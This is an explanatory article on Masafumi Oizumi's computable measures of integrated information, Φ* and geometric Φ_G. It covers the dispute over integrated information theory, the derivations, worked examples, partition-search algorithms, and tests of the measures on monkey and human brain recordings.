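# Masafumi Oizumi's Computable Measures of Integrated Information and Their Use for Judging Machine Consciousness

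## What integrated information is and why it was hard to compute

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first set out in 2004. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that it generates information as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. Tononi calls this surplus integrated information, written Φ (phi). Nobody can calculate the theory's own Φ for a living brain. Masafumi Oizumi, a theoretical neuroscientist, set out to find versions of it that researchers can estimate from recorded activity. From April 2014 to March 2017, he held a grant titled *Building a consciousness meter commonly applicable for various conscious states*.

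That work produced two measures. Φ* (phi star) is the information about a system's past that is lost when one decodes its present state as if its parts were independent. Geometric integrated information, Φ_G, is the distance between a system's actual statistics and the nearest statistics in which no part influences another over time. The grant's final report mentions one application to people. In brain scans, integrated information was lower when they looked at meaningful images than at meaningless ones. This compares two kinds of seeing, so it falls short of testing whether integrated information can measure consciousness.

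Oizumi worked in Tononi's laboratory from October 2011 to October 2013. He shares first authorship with Larissa Albantakis of Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi's *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2014), which set out the theory's third version, including a more complicated form of the quantity that his later measures simplify for practical use. Both measures appeared in journals in 2016, when he worked at the RIKEN Brain Science Institute near Tokyo, in the team of the mathematician Shun-ichi Amari, and at Monash University in Australia with the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya. He now runs a laboratory at the University of Tokyo, but his appointment there came after the measures, in April 2019, according to researchmap's *Masafumi Oizumi*, an entry in a Japanese directory of researchers.

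### The theory and the dispute over it

Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, motivate the definition with two devices. A photodiode detects whether a screen is light or dark. It has two states, so entering one rules out only the other, which is 1 bit of information. A person's experience of the same dark screen rules out an enormous number of other possible experiences. But having many states isn't enough for consciousness. A camera chip with a million such photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states, and few people would call it conscious. Its photodiodes do not affect one another, so the camera would perform exactly as before if someone cut the chip into a million pieces. A brain, by contrast, stops working properly when its elements lose their connections. Balduzzi and Tononi use this difference to explain why the cerebellum contributes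 nothing to consciousness, even though it has more neurons than the regions that matter for it.

By 2014 IIT held that an experience is identical to the causal structure generated by a particular set of elements, and that integrated information is its quantity. That set, called a complex, is the one with the maximum integrated information. These strong claims drew criticism, and in September 2023, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who helped write it, told Scientific American (*Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*) that he meant something with little scientific support that is presented as established. The signatories also worried about consequences, and Medical Xpress (2023) lists coma care, abortion and the regulation of AI among the matters that public belief in IIT might affect. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist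 who does not endorse IIT, rejected the label and thought the theory's core claims were harder to test because they are more ambitious. In 2025, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* that those claims are untestable even in principle. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness* that the charge exposes a crisis in the rival view that consciousness is a matter of computation and function.

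The largest experimental test so far came from a consortium that included supporters of IIT and of its main competitor, global neuronal workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the broadcasting of information across the brain. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, recorded brain activity in 256 people who viewed faces, objects and letters. As IIT's supporters had predicted, some activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image did. The sustained synchrony they had also predicted there did not appear, though the consortium says this may be because it had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas. A central prediction of global neuronal workspace theory also failed. The consortium tested predictions about brain regions and did not calculate Φ, because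 the mathematical core of either theory is hard to test directly. The results therefore bear on Tononi's proposal about where consciousness sits in the brain, but only indirectly on whether integrated information tracks consciousness, which a usable measure would help to test.

### Entropy, mutual information, divergence and partition

Four ideas from information theory and its surroundings are enough to state the definition.

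Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy in bits is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A unit that is on or off with equal probability has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is always on has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the past state of a system and Y its present state, some fixed interval later. Then

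I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where the last term is the uncertainty about the past that remains once one knows the present. Suppose a unit starts on or off with equal probability and then keeps its state. Its present gives away its past, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the unit instead takes a random value at every step, the mutual information is 0. Neuroscientists more often use mutual information to relate brain activity to something outside, such as a picture on a screen. Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective*, the paper that introduces Φ*, call that extrinsic information. The information in IIT is intrinsic: it relates the system's present only to its own past.

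Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one probability distribution, q, stands in for another, p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x)).

If a unit is always on and a model gives on and off equal odds, the divergence from the truth to the model is log₂(1 / ½), or 1 bit. Divergence is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are the same. It also depends on which distribution is the truth and which is the model. If the unit is on half the time and the model has it always on, the divergence is infinite, because the model gives zero probability to the off state, which does occur.

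A partition divides the elements of a system into non-overlapping parts that together make up the whole. *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015), the preprint that introduces Φ_G, uses the example of two units, A and B, each of which switches on exactly when A and B differed one step earlier (the exclusive-or, or XOR, rule). If all four past states are equally likely, the pair's present state reveals whether A and B differed, which is 1 bit of information. If the pair is partitioned into A alone and B alone, someone who sees only A's present state learns nothing about A's past, since B could have been either on or off. The same holds for B, so the 1 bit is available only from the pair as a whole.

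### The formula of IIT 2.0

The second version of the theory, IIT 2.0, turns this into a subtraction. Write Xᵢ and Yᵢ for the past and present states of part i. Then

Φ = I(X; Y) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ),

with every past state of the system taken as equally likely. For the XOR pair the whole has 1 bit and the parts have 0 each, so Φ is 1 bit.

Balduzzi and Tononi's own definition uses a divergence calculated from a single present state. Suppose both units of the XOR pair are on. Given the whole, two pasts are possible, A on with B off or the reverse, each with probability ½. Given only the separate parts, all four pasts remain possible, each with probability ¼. The divergence from the first distribution to the second is 1 bit, the same as before. Barrett and Seth (2011) show in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data* that, in general, averaging this divergence over the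 present states gives the subtraction above, but only if the past states are equally likely. Writing Φ as a divergence also ensures that it is never negative.

The equal probabilities represent an intervention. Balduzzi and Tononi imagine forcing the system into each of its possible states in turn and noting what follows. Their example is three connected AND gates, which have eight possible states. Only one of the eight leads to the state 001, so entering 001 rules out seven possible previous states and generates 3 bits. Four of the eight lead to 000, so entering that state generates only 1 bit. The information depends on what the system would have done from states it may never have been in.

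Φ also depends on where one draws the partition. For example, four units might form two pairs, in which each unit copies its partner's last state and the pairs have no contact. The whole system generates 4 bits of information. If the partition separates the pairs, each pair accounts for 2 bits and Φ is 0, as it should be for two unconnected systems. If the partition instead splits both pairs, the parts account for none of the information and Φ is 4 bits. IIT therefore requires calculating Φ at the minimum information partition, the cut that loses the least information.

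### Why nobody could compute it for a brain

The formula works for a handful of logic gates. Balduzzi and Tononi's examples have a dozen elements or fewer, and even for these they mostly considered only divisions into two parts. Applying the formula to brain recordings raises several difficulties.

The first problem is the assumption that all states are "equally likely". For a unit that is on or off, giving each state the same probability produces the maximum entropy distribution. Electrical signals from a brain vary continuously, and a continuous quantity that can take any value has no maximum entropy distribution, because spreading the probability more widely can always raise the entropy. Barrett and Seth avoid this in some comparisons by fixing the variance of each signal at its observed level, but then the result depends on that choice. They also point out a related problem, which is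 that the formula assumes the next state depends only on the current one. In most biological systems earlier states matter too, and there are several ways to set a whole history to "maximum uncertainty", with no obvious reason to prefer any of them.

Calculating Φ requires a complete table of transition probabilities, which gives the chance of moving from each possible state to every other. The monkey recordings that Oizumi, Amari and colleagues used to try out Φ* had 64 channels, sampled a thousand times a second. Even if an experimenter reduced every signal to on or off, those channels would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ joint states. A brain that entered a new state at every sample would need almost 600 million years to visit each state once, and estimating probabilities requires many visits, so a recording would leave most of the table empty.

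Finding the right partition is also hard, because a system of n elements can split into two parts in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. That is 2,047 ways for twelve elements and roughly nine billion billion for 64, not counting splits into three or more parts. Checking them all is infeasible for any recording of a useful size.

To solve the problems of distribution and transition table, Barrett and Seth proposed replacing the equal probabilities with the observed frequencies of the system's states. If the signals are roughly Gaussian, this requires only their variances and covariances, which are easy to estimate. Oizumi and his co-authors accepted this change but objected that the subtraction can give meaningless results, such as negative integrated information, when the past states aren't equally likely. Φ* and Φ_G are two measures designed to fix this.

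### Observing a system and perturbing it

Computing integrated information from observed states changes what it measures, which matters for any conclusion about consciousness. If a single couple, two units that copy each other, starts with both units switched off, they stay off forever. An observational measure, which uses only the states the system actually enters, gives 0 because the past was never uncertain, so the present cannot reduce any uncertainty. A perturbational measure, which puts the couple into each of its four possible states, gives 2 bits. In Barrett and Seth's terms, the observational number describes a process and the perturbational one comes closer to a capacity. They were willing to revise the theory to treat consciousness as a process.

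Tononi's group, by contrast, still perturbs the elements into all their possible states in IIT 3.0, and now counts effects as well as causes. A mechanism's information is the smaller of what its current state specifies about the system's past and about the system's future. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) explicitly require a uniform distribution over possible states instead of an observed one. They also require a value for the system's current state, and reject an average over states as an outside observer's quantity. Φ* and Φ_G are averages over observed distributions, so they depart from the current theory on both counts.

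Oizumi and his co-authors started from IIT 2.0 because its measure is simpler and more feasible to calculate than that of IIT 3.0. In the Φ* paper, they leave open how to use observed data to account for both directions, towards causes and towards effects. Mutual information has the same value in both directions of time, so it cannot separate them. In the Φ_G preprint, "causal" refers to a statistical dependence inferred from limited observation, which need not correspond to physical causation. Φ* equals the Φ of IIT 2.0 for the same partition when the past states are equally likely. A working brain does not visit its possible states equally often, and how far the two values then differ depends on its activity as well as its wiring.

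## How to calculate Φ* and geometric integrated information

Once the partition is given, we still need to measure how much information is lost when the parts are treated as separate, using only the states that the system actually visits. Oizumi and colleagues set two requirements for this measure. It must not fall below 0, because the parts cannot generate more information than the whole. It must also not exceed I, the mutual information between the past and present of the whole system, because a system cannot lose more information than it has. The Φ of IIT 2.0 meets both requirements.

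### Two measures that break the bounds

Barrett and Seth's switch to observed frequencies produced two measures. One can write the formula of IIT 2.0 with mutual information or with entropy, and the two forms agree when past states are equally likely. With observed frequencies they come apart:

Φ_I = I(X; Y) − Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ)

Φ_SI = Σᵢ H(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) − H(Y | X).

Φ_SI is the extra uncertainty about the present when one predicts each part only from its own past. The mathematician Nihat Ay had already studied it as a measure of complexity called stochastic interaction. Barrett and Seth wrote it with X and Y exchanged, which makes no difference if the system's statistics stay constant over time. The version above comes from the Φ_G preprint by Oizumi and colleagues.

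Φ_SI exceeds Φ_I by Σᵢ H(Yᵢ) − H(Y), which measures how strongly the parts correlate at the present moment. Such correlation causes both measures to fail.

If two units have no connections, not even to themselves, and receive noise with a correlation of 0.9, their past carries no information about their present, so I is 0. But because the noise makes them vary together, Φ_SI is −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits, which breaks the upper bound. If two units are instead always identical and each keeps one bit from one moment to the next, the whole and each part carry the same bit. Φ_I subtracts it twice and gives −1 bit, which breaks the lower bound.

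Oizumi and colleagues suggest that Barrett and Seth missed these failures because their simulated networks all had uncorrelated noise. Both failures also appear in recordings from a monkey's brain.

### Φ*: the cost of decoding the parts separately

Φ* keeps the first term of Φ_I and replaces the second. Someone who sees the system's present state, y, can best guess its past state, x, by choosing the x that makes y most probable. This requires the true distribution p(y | x), which includes every influence of one part on another. The method is called matched decoding, and I is the most information about the past that it can extract.

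A mismatched decoder uses a false distribution instead. For Φ*, this is the one in which each part depends only on its own past:

q(y | x) = Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The system still behaves as it did before, and only the decoder's model of it is wrong. If I* is the information that this decoder can extract, then

Φ* = I − I*.

The formula for I* comes from communication theory, where researchers in the 1990s studied receivers with a wrong model of their channel:

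I*(β) = −Σ_y p(y) log₂ Σ_x p(x) q(y | x)^β + Σ_{x,y} p(x, y) log₂ q(y | x)^β.

I* is the largest value that this expression reaches as β varies. The exponent β sets how much weight the decoder gives its evidence, and a value below 1 makes its estimates less certain. Suppose that two noisy units are always identical. The factorised distribution q counts the same evidence twice, so decoding with q unchanged would give overconfident estimates. Setting β to ½ corrects this exactly, so I* equals I and Φ* is 0.

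Both bounds follow from the formula. I*(β) is 0 at β = 0, so its maximum is at least 0 and Φ* cannot exceed I. For any β, the difference I − I*(β) is a Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true joint distribution to the one implied by the decoder's model, so Φ* cannot be negative. *Geometry of Information Integration* (Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi, 2017) defines Φ* directly in terms of this divergence.

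The formula also shows why Φ* equals the Φ of IIT 2.0 when past states are equally likely, which Oizumi and colleagues prove in a supplement. Equal probabilities make the parts' past states independent, so the sum over x splits into a separate factor for each part. The expression then peaks at β = 1, where its value is Σᵢ I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ), the term that IIT 2.0 subtracts. Because the argument needs only this independence, Φ* and Φ_I can differ only when the parts' past states are correlated.

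For a large system, the practical route is again to treat the signals as Gaussian and work from their covariances. Let B be the matrix that predicts each part's present from its own past by linear regression, with zeros between parts. Let S be the covariance of the errors within each part, again with zeros between parts, and N the number of units. In natural logarithms,

I*(β) = ½ ln(|V| / |S/β|) + ½ tr(V⁻¹ Σ(Y)) − βN/2, where V = S/β + B Σ(X) Bᵀ.

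Here Σ(X) and Σ(Y) are the covariance matrices of the past and present states, |·| is the determinant, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing by ln 2 converts the result to bits. The mutual information is I = ½ ln(|Σ(Y)| / |Σ(E)|), where Σ(E) is the covariance matrix of the errors in predicting the present from the whole past.

One still has to find β. Oizumi and colleagues say that β solves a quadratic equation in the Gaussian case, but the equation is generally of a higher degree with two or more units. Searching for β numerically is safer, and it is easy because β is a single number and the curve has a single peak. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) report a mistake in Oizumi's group's version of the Gaussian formula. They derived the formula again, and their simulations match the earlier ones.

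### Φ_G: the distance to the nearest disconnected model

Φ_G starts from the joint distribution of past and present, p(X, Y), which Oizumi and colleagues call the full model. They compare it with disconnected models, distributions q(X, Y) in which the present of each part depends on that part's own past and on no other part's past:

q(Yᵢ | X) = q(Yᵢ | Xᵢ) for every part i.

Many distributions satisfy this constraint. Information geometry, a field that Amari founded, treats distributions as points in a space, and the disconnected models form a surface within it. The full model usually lies off the surface. Projecting it means finding the point on the surface with the smallest divergence from it, and that divergence is Φ_G:

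Φ_G = min_q D(p ‖ q).

The constraint allows the parts to be correlated at the same moment. If two units receive the same noise, the disconnected model can include that noise, so the noise adds nothing to Φ_G.

The surface is curved, so in general one has to find the nearest point numerically. In the Gaussian case the full model is Y = AX + E, where A holds the connection weights and E is noise with covariance Σ(E). The disconnected model is Y = A′X + E′, with zeros in A′ wherever a weight would link different parts. Any choice of A′ leaves larger prediction errors, with covariance

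Σ(E)′ = Σ(E) + (A − A′) Σ(X) (A − A′)ᵀ.

One searches for the A′ that makes the determinant of this matrix smallest. Then

Φ_G = ½ log₂(|Σ(E)′| / |Σ(E)|).

Φ_G is thus the loss of predictive accuracy that results from ignoring other parts' pasts. This ties it to Granger causality, a method from economics that tests whether one signal's past improves the prediction of another. (Amari and colleagues print the ratio upside down, which would make Φ_G negative.)

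Removing different links from the model gives other familiar quantities, such as transfer entropy. Transfer entropy measures how much one unit's past improves a prediction of another unit's present that already uses the rest of the system's past.

| Measure | What the disconnected model lacks | Gaussian condition |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, I | Every link from past to present | A′ = 0 |
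| Transfer entropy | The link from one chosen unit to another | One entry of A′ is 0 |
| Φ_G | Every link from one part's past to another part's present | Entries of A′ between parts are 0 |
| Φ_SI | The same links, and correlated noise between parts | Entries of A′ and Σ(E)′ between parts are 0 |

Any model that satisfies the conditions for Φ_SI also satisfies those for Φ_G. The search for Φ_G therefore covers a larger set of models, so Φ_G is at most Φ_SI. Φ_G is also at most I, because that set includes a model with every link between past and present cut. Φ_SI can exceed I, because a system whose past and present are independent can still have correlated units in the present, which the conditions for Φ_SI rule out.

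Φ* cannot exceed Φ_SI either. At β = 1, I − I*(β) equals Φ_SI minus the nonnegative divergence between the actual present states and those that q predicts. Choosing the β that maximizes I*(β) cannot raise this difference.

Amari and colleagues compare Φ_SI, Φ* and Φ_G with a fourth measure, which deletes the same links as Φ_G, but from an undirected graph of dependencies. This fourth measure satisfies both bounds and is never larger than Φ* or Φ_SI. But in the Gaussian case, its best disconnected model still has non-zero weights between the parts, so some influence between them remains. They prefer Φ_G because it removes only the influences between parts over time.

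### Two worked examples

In the XOR pair, where each unit is on exactly when the two units differed one step earlier, I is 1 bit. Given only its own past state, each unit is equally likely to be on or off. The factorised distribution q therefore gives every present state of the pair a probability of ¼, whatever the past state was. Decoding with q recovers no information about the past, so I* is 0 and Φ* is 1 bit.

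For Φ_G, the best disconnected model predicts that the two units will agree, but gives equal probability to both being on and both being off. It therefore gives probability ½ to what actually happens, so its divergence is 1 bit. No disconnected model has a smaller divergence. Suppose such a model gives the first unit probability a₀ of being on if it was off, and a₁ if it was on. The divergence is then at least −¼ log₂[a₀(1 − a₀)a₁(1 − a₁)]. This bound is smallest when a₀ and a₁ are both ½, where it equals 1 bit.

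Φ_SI is 2 bits, twice the information the system has, because it also removes the dependence between the two present states and so counts each unit's uncertainty separately, even though the units share one outcome. If X and Y were exchanged, Φ_SI would be 1 bit, because this pair's statistics change over time. The transfer entropy is 1 bit in each direction, so the sum is also 2 bits.

The Gaussian example has two units. The next value of each is 0.4 times its own current value, plus 0.4 times the other's, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. In the steady state, each unit has a variance of 1.89 and their covariance is 0.89. The determinant of Σ(X) is 2.78 and that of Σ(E) is 1, so I = ½ log₂ 2.78, or about 0.74 bits.

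Predicting each unit from its own past alone raises the error variance from 1 to 1.235, so Φ_SI = ½ log₂(1.235²) ≈ 0.305 bits. The best disconnected model for Φ_G gives each unit a weight of about 0.62 on its own past. This model can also have correlated noise, and the best covariance of about −0.15 lowers the determinant to 1.509 and Φ_G to 0.297 bits. For Φ*, the best β is about 0.88. The mismatched decoder recovers 0.53 of the 0.74 bits, so Φ* is 0.21 bits.

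The table lists these results alongside the earlier cases and adds a last row for the Gaussian pair with correlated noise. All values are in bits.

| System | I | Φ_I | Φ_SI | Φ* | Φ_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No connections, noise correlation 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Identical units that keep one bit | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR pair | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights of 0.4, independent noise | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.305 | 0.21 | 0.297 |
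| Weights of 0.4, noise correlation 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.65 | 1.24 | 0.002 | 0.297 |

### Where Φ* and Φ_G disagree

In the last row, Φ* is almost zero, while Φ_G is the same as it was without the correlation. Mediano and colleagues ran this model at many levels of noise correlation and preferred Φ*. They argue that as the correlation approaches 1, the whole becomes a collection of copies of its parts, so a good measure should approach 0.

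The disagreement comes from the difference between the two units, which accounts for about 0.24 of the 0.297 bits in Φ_G. When the noise is strongly correlated, that difference is tiny, but the noise in it is equally tiny, so the information in it stays the same. In a real recording, measurement error would swamp such a small signal. A defender of Φ_G can reply that the connections have not changed, so a measure of influence between parts shouldn't change either.

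Mediano and colleagues also compared six eight-node networks with the same overall connection strength and uncorrelated noise. Φ* and Φ_G ranked them almost identically, with only the third and fifth places swapped. Both measures were highest for a ring in which each node drives the next and lowest for a fully connected network. This agreement is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare systems rather than interpret absolute values. However, mutual information, which is much simpler to calculate, gave exactly the same ranking as Φ_G, so Φ_G added nothing to this comparison. In random networks of fixed overall strength, Φ* was highest at an intermediate density of connections, whereas Φ_G kept rising with density. All these systems were linear and Gaussian, so the simulations are weak evidence about other kinds of systems.

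The upper bound is open to dispute. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2016) considers two bits that start at 00 and then jump at random to 00 or 11. The mutual information I is 0, but Φ_SI is 1 bit. Tegmark calls it debatable whether this should count as integration, since no information flows between the bits, but shared information flows into both and links them. If this counts as integration, the right upper bound for Φ_SI is the total information that the parts share across both moments, which Φ_SI does not exceed.

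The case for Oizumi's bound seems stronger for a measure meant to follow IIT. The Φ of IIT 2.0 obeys it, and the influence of a common outside source is not an effect of the system on itself. Tegmark also concedes that Φ_SI gives an arguably undesirable answer when two bits are always equal but take a new random value at each step. The bound's practical drawback is that if two brain areas influence each other faster than the equipment takes samples, their interaction looks like shared noise, and neither Φ* nor Φ_G counts it.

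Φ* is better for someone who wants the measure closest to IIT 2.0's quantity, or who expects many parts to carry the same signal. Φ_G is better for measuring how much the parts influence one another over time, if shared noise should not affect the result. Φ_SI is useful as a quick check because it needs no search and is never smaller than the other two, so if it is close to 0, they are too. According to Mediano and colleagues, it is also the only one of the three with known estimators for continuous data that are far from Gaussian.

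A more basic objection is that no single number can adequately measure integrated information. In *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025) divide the information that passes from a two-part system's past to its present into 16 kinds. In the past, information may be redundant (available from either part), unique to the first part, unique to the second, or synergistic (available only from both together). It may take any of the same four forms in the present, which gives the 16 kinds.

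Three pairs of binary units, each with a Φ_I of 1 bit, illustrate how the measures differ. In the first pair, one unit's state moves to the other unit. In the second, one unit becomes the XOR of both. In the third, the units take random values, but whether the number of on units is odd or even never changes. Φ* is also 1 bit for all three pairs, so neither Φ_I nor Φ* distinguishes a simple transfer from a pattern that exists only in the pair as a whole. Φ_G is 1 bit for the first two pairs but 0 for the third. In the third pair, each unit's present state alone is independent of the past, so the actual distribution already satisfies the constraint on disconnected models. The whole can therefore carry information its parts lack even when Φ_G is 0.

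The decomposition also explains why the transfer entropies in the XOR pair sum to 2 bits. One synergistic bit becomes redundant, and the transfer entropy in each direction includes it. However, quantifying the 16 kinds requires choosing a definition of redundancy, and researchers have not agreed on one. Mediano and colleagues repeated their analyses with two definitions and reached the same conclusions, but acknowledge that other definitions might give different results.

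## Finding the weakest partition and testing the measures on brains

Computing Φ* or Φ_G requires a partition. Starting from a recording, a researcher has to choose the channels and the time lag, estimate the covariances, search for the minimum information partition, and then search for the complex, which is the set of channels with the most integrated information.

### Preparing the recording

Electrodes on the surface of the brain pick up shared interference that looks like correlation. To reduce it, researchers usually subtract one electrode's signal from its neighbour's. Oizumi and colleagues did this with 128 electrodes on a monkey's brain, which gave them 64 channels.

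The lag should match the speed at which the channels influence one another. In the monkey, Φ* was highest at a lag of about 20 milliseconds. In *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states*, Munn, Müller and colleagues (2023) simulated cortical neurons and compared them with recordings from sleep and anaesthesia. The team chose a lag of 15 milliseconds because it gave the highest Φ*. A comparison between two brain states needs the same lag for both, because choosing the best lag for each could itself create a difference.

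If the signals are roughly Gaussian, 64 channels require estimating 2,080 variances and covariances within one moment and 4,096 covariances between past and present. This is workable with a minute of data at 100 samples a second, which has 6,000 time points, but harder with short windows. Haun, Oizumi and colleagues (2017), in *Conscious Perception as Integrated Information Patterns in Human Electrocorticography*, wanted to follow perception in windows of 200 milliseconds, so they averaged covariances over several trials and used shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards a simpler pattern. They also point to the Practical PHI Toolbox, free Matlab code for calculating Φ*.

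### Searching for the minimum information partition

There are 2^N ways to assign N channels to a left or right group. Swapping the two groups gives the same partition, so only half of these assignments, 2^(N−1), are distinct. One of them puts every channel in the same group, which leaves 2^(N−1) − 1 two-way partitions. Four channels, for example, have 7.

A search can avoid checking them all if the information loss is submodular. Let f(S) be the loss from separating a set of channels S from the rest. Then f is submodular if, whenever S lies inside a larger set T and channel u is in neither,

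f(S ∪ {u}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {u}) − f(T).

Adding a channel to a small set raises f by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. Entropy has this property because the larger set already contains at least as much information about the new channel. The mutual information between S and the remaining channels also has it, because it equals the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole system, which is constant.

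Maurice Queyranne's algorithm finds the minimum of any submodular f that has the same value for S as for the remaining channels. It orders the channels, starting from any one of them. At each step it adds the channel u with the smallest f(W ∪ {u}) − f({u}), where W is the set of channels already ordered. This is roughly the channel most closely tied to W. Queyranne proved that no partition separating the last two channels in this order loses less than cutting off the last one alone. The algorithm records that loss and merges the two channels into one unit, because any better partition must keep them together. It then repeats the process with one unit fewer. After N − 1 rounds, the smallest recorded loss is the minimum.

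Hidaka and Oizumi (2018), in *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss*, applied this algorithm to the mutual information between parts, which resembles the loss function in the first version of IIT. For 40 elements, the search took 1 second, while checking every partition would take an estimated 123 days. Φ_SI and Φ_G are not submodular, so the algorithm may not find the partition that minimizes them.

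Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, tested how often it does. They also timed the search on simulated networks of 3 to 60 elements and fitted curves to the results. The times below come from those curves, and the last two rows extrapolate beyond the sizes they timed.

| Elements | Two-way partitions | Evaluations by Queyranne's algorithm | Time for Φ_SI | Time for Φ_G |
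|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 524,287 | 2,679 | 1.4 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
| 50 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 41,699 | 24 seconds | 2 hours |
| 64 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 87,423 | 50 seconds | 6.5 hours |
| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | about 333,000 | 197 seconds | 55 hours |

Checking every partition of 100 elements for Φ_SI would take about 10²⁵ seconds, more than 20 million times the age of the universe. Queyranne's algorithm takes time that grows as about N^3.1 for Φ_SI and N^4.8 for Φ_G, where N is the number of elements. Φ_G takes longer to compute because each evaluation needs a numerical search for the nearest disconnected model.

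Kitazono and his co-authors tested the algorithm's accuracy on networks of 14 elements, small enough to check all 8,191 partitions. They generated 100 networks for each of four settings. For Φ_SI, the algorithm found the right partition every time. For Φ_G, it did so in every randomly connected network and in 97% of networks made of two halves with no connections between them. In the other 3%, it chose the second- or third-ranked partition, whose Φ_G was close to the true minimum of 0. But that partition cut off a single element instead of separating the halves, which makes two unconnected systems look like one weakly integrated system. This is a serious mistake for anyone who wants to find a system's boundaries, even though the Φ_G value is nearly right.

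The correct answer isn't known for larger networks, so Kitazono and colleagues compared their results with those of a second method, which moves randomly among partitions and favours those with low Φ. The two methods agreed in every trial, with 50 elements for Φ_SI and 20 for Φ_G. They also agreed for Φ_SI on a monkey recording using all 64 channels, but Φ_G was too slow to test at that size. None of these tests used Φ*.

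Good results on these data do not guarantee good results on other data, so Kitazono and colleagues recommend two checks. The first compares the algorithm with an exhaustive search on small random subsets of the channels, and the second compares it with the random search on larger subsets. If the algorithm does at least as well as the random search, it is reasonable to use it on the full set of channels.

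### Comparing partitions of different sizes

Even a perfect search needs a fair way to compare partitions. Cutting a system into more parts severs more links and loses more information, and an even split tends to lose more than cutting off a single channel. Without a correction, the partition that loses the least information is therefore always a two-way split and tends to be uneven.

IIT 2.0 corrects for this when choosing the partition by dividing Φ by (m − 1) times the smallest entropy of any part, where m is the number of parts. This works for units that are on or off, but the entropy of a continuous signal depends on the unit of measurement and can be negative. For example, a Gaussian signal with a variance of 1 has an entropy of 2.05 bits. Expressed in units ten times as large, the same signal has a variance of 0.01 and an entropy of −1.27 bits. Switching from microvolts to millivolts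 could therefore change which partition is chosen. The corrected measure is also no longer submodular. IIT 3.0 dropped the correction, and Kitazono and colleagues consider it an open question whether to correct and how.

### Searching for the complex

Finding the complex requires searching over subsets as well as partitions. A system of N channels has 2^N − N − 1 subsets with at least two members, and each has its own minimum information partition. Adding a channel to a subset can lower its integrated information. In one of the patients Haun and colleagues studied, a set of three channels had more Φ* than the set of four that contained it, because the fourth was only weakly tied to the others.

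Queyranne's algorithm cannot find the complex directly, but Oizumi's group later developed a shortcut for finding it. Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025) used this shortcut on brain scans in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*. It requires that the loss across a cut never falls when more elements join either side. If a subset straddles the weakest partition of the whole system, the same cut divides the subset and loses no more there than in the whole, so the subset's minimum loss cannot be higher than the whole system's. Any smaller set that is more tightly integrated than the whole must therefore lie entirely on one side of the cut. The method splits the system at its weakest partition, splits each side in the same way, and continues down to single elements, which leaves at most N − 1 candidates to compare.

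The shortcut always finds the weakest partition when the measure is the mutual information between parts or the summed strength of links in a network. It is not guaranteed to do so for Φ_SI and Φ_G, because they are not submodular.

### What the measures found in brains

The monkey recording was mainly a test of the formulas. Oizumi and colleagues calculated Φ* at lags from 1 to 500 milliseconds and found that it always stayed between 0 and the mutual information, as a measure of integrated information should. Φ_I was negative at short lags, and Φ_SI remained large at long lags even as the mutual information approached 0. The team treated each of the 64 channels as its own part, which gives the largest Φ* of any partition, instead of searching for the minimum information partition. The monkey was awake throughout, so the recording did not test how Φ* relates to consciousness.

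Boly, Sasai and colleagues (2015), in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation*, compared different experiences in awake people. Six people watched four minutes of Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*, the same film cut into four-second pieces and shuffled, and "TV noise" made by scrambling the pixels of each frame. Each person saw each version 30 times in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood oxygen. The researchers averaged the 30 responses and calculated Φ* for random sets of 80 brain regions. For each set, they tried 1,000 of the roughly 5 × 10²² ways to split it into two groups of 40 and kept the lowest value.

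Φ* was highest for the film, lower for the shuffled film and lowest for the noise. The difference was small, only about 4% between film and noise at a lag of 4 seconds. In one of the two collections of regions, one person had the highest value for noise. (The final report on Oizumi's grant gives the opposite direction, with lower values for meaningful images. If it refers to this experiment, the published figures contradict it.)

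An older measure, Neural Complexity, which uses only correlations at the same moment, ranked the three versions in the same order with a larger gap of 10–12%. The study therefore gives little reason to think Φ* detects anything beyond a change in correlation. Boly and colleagues call both sets of values "extremely undersampled approximations".

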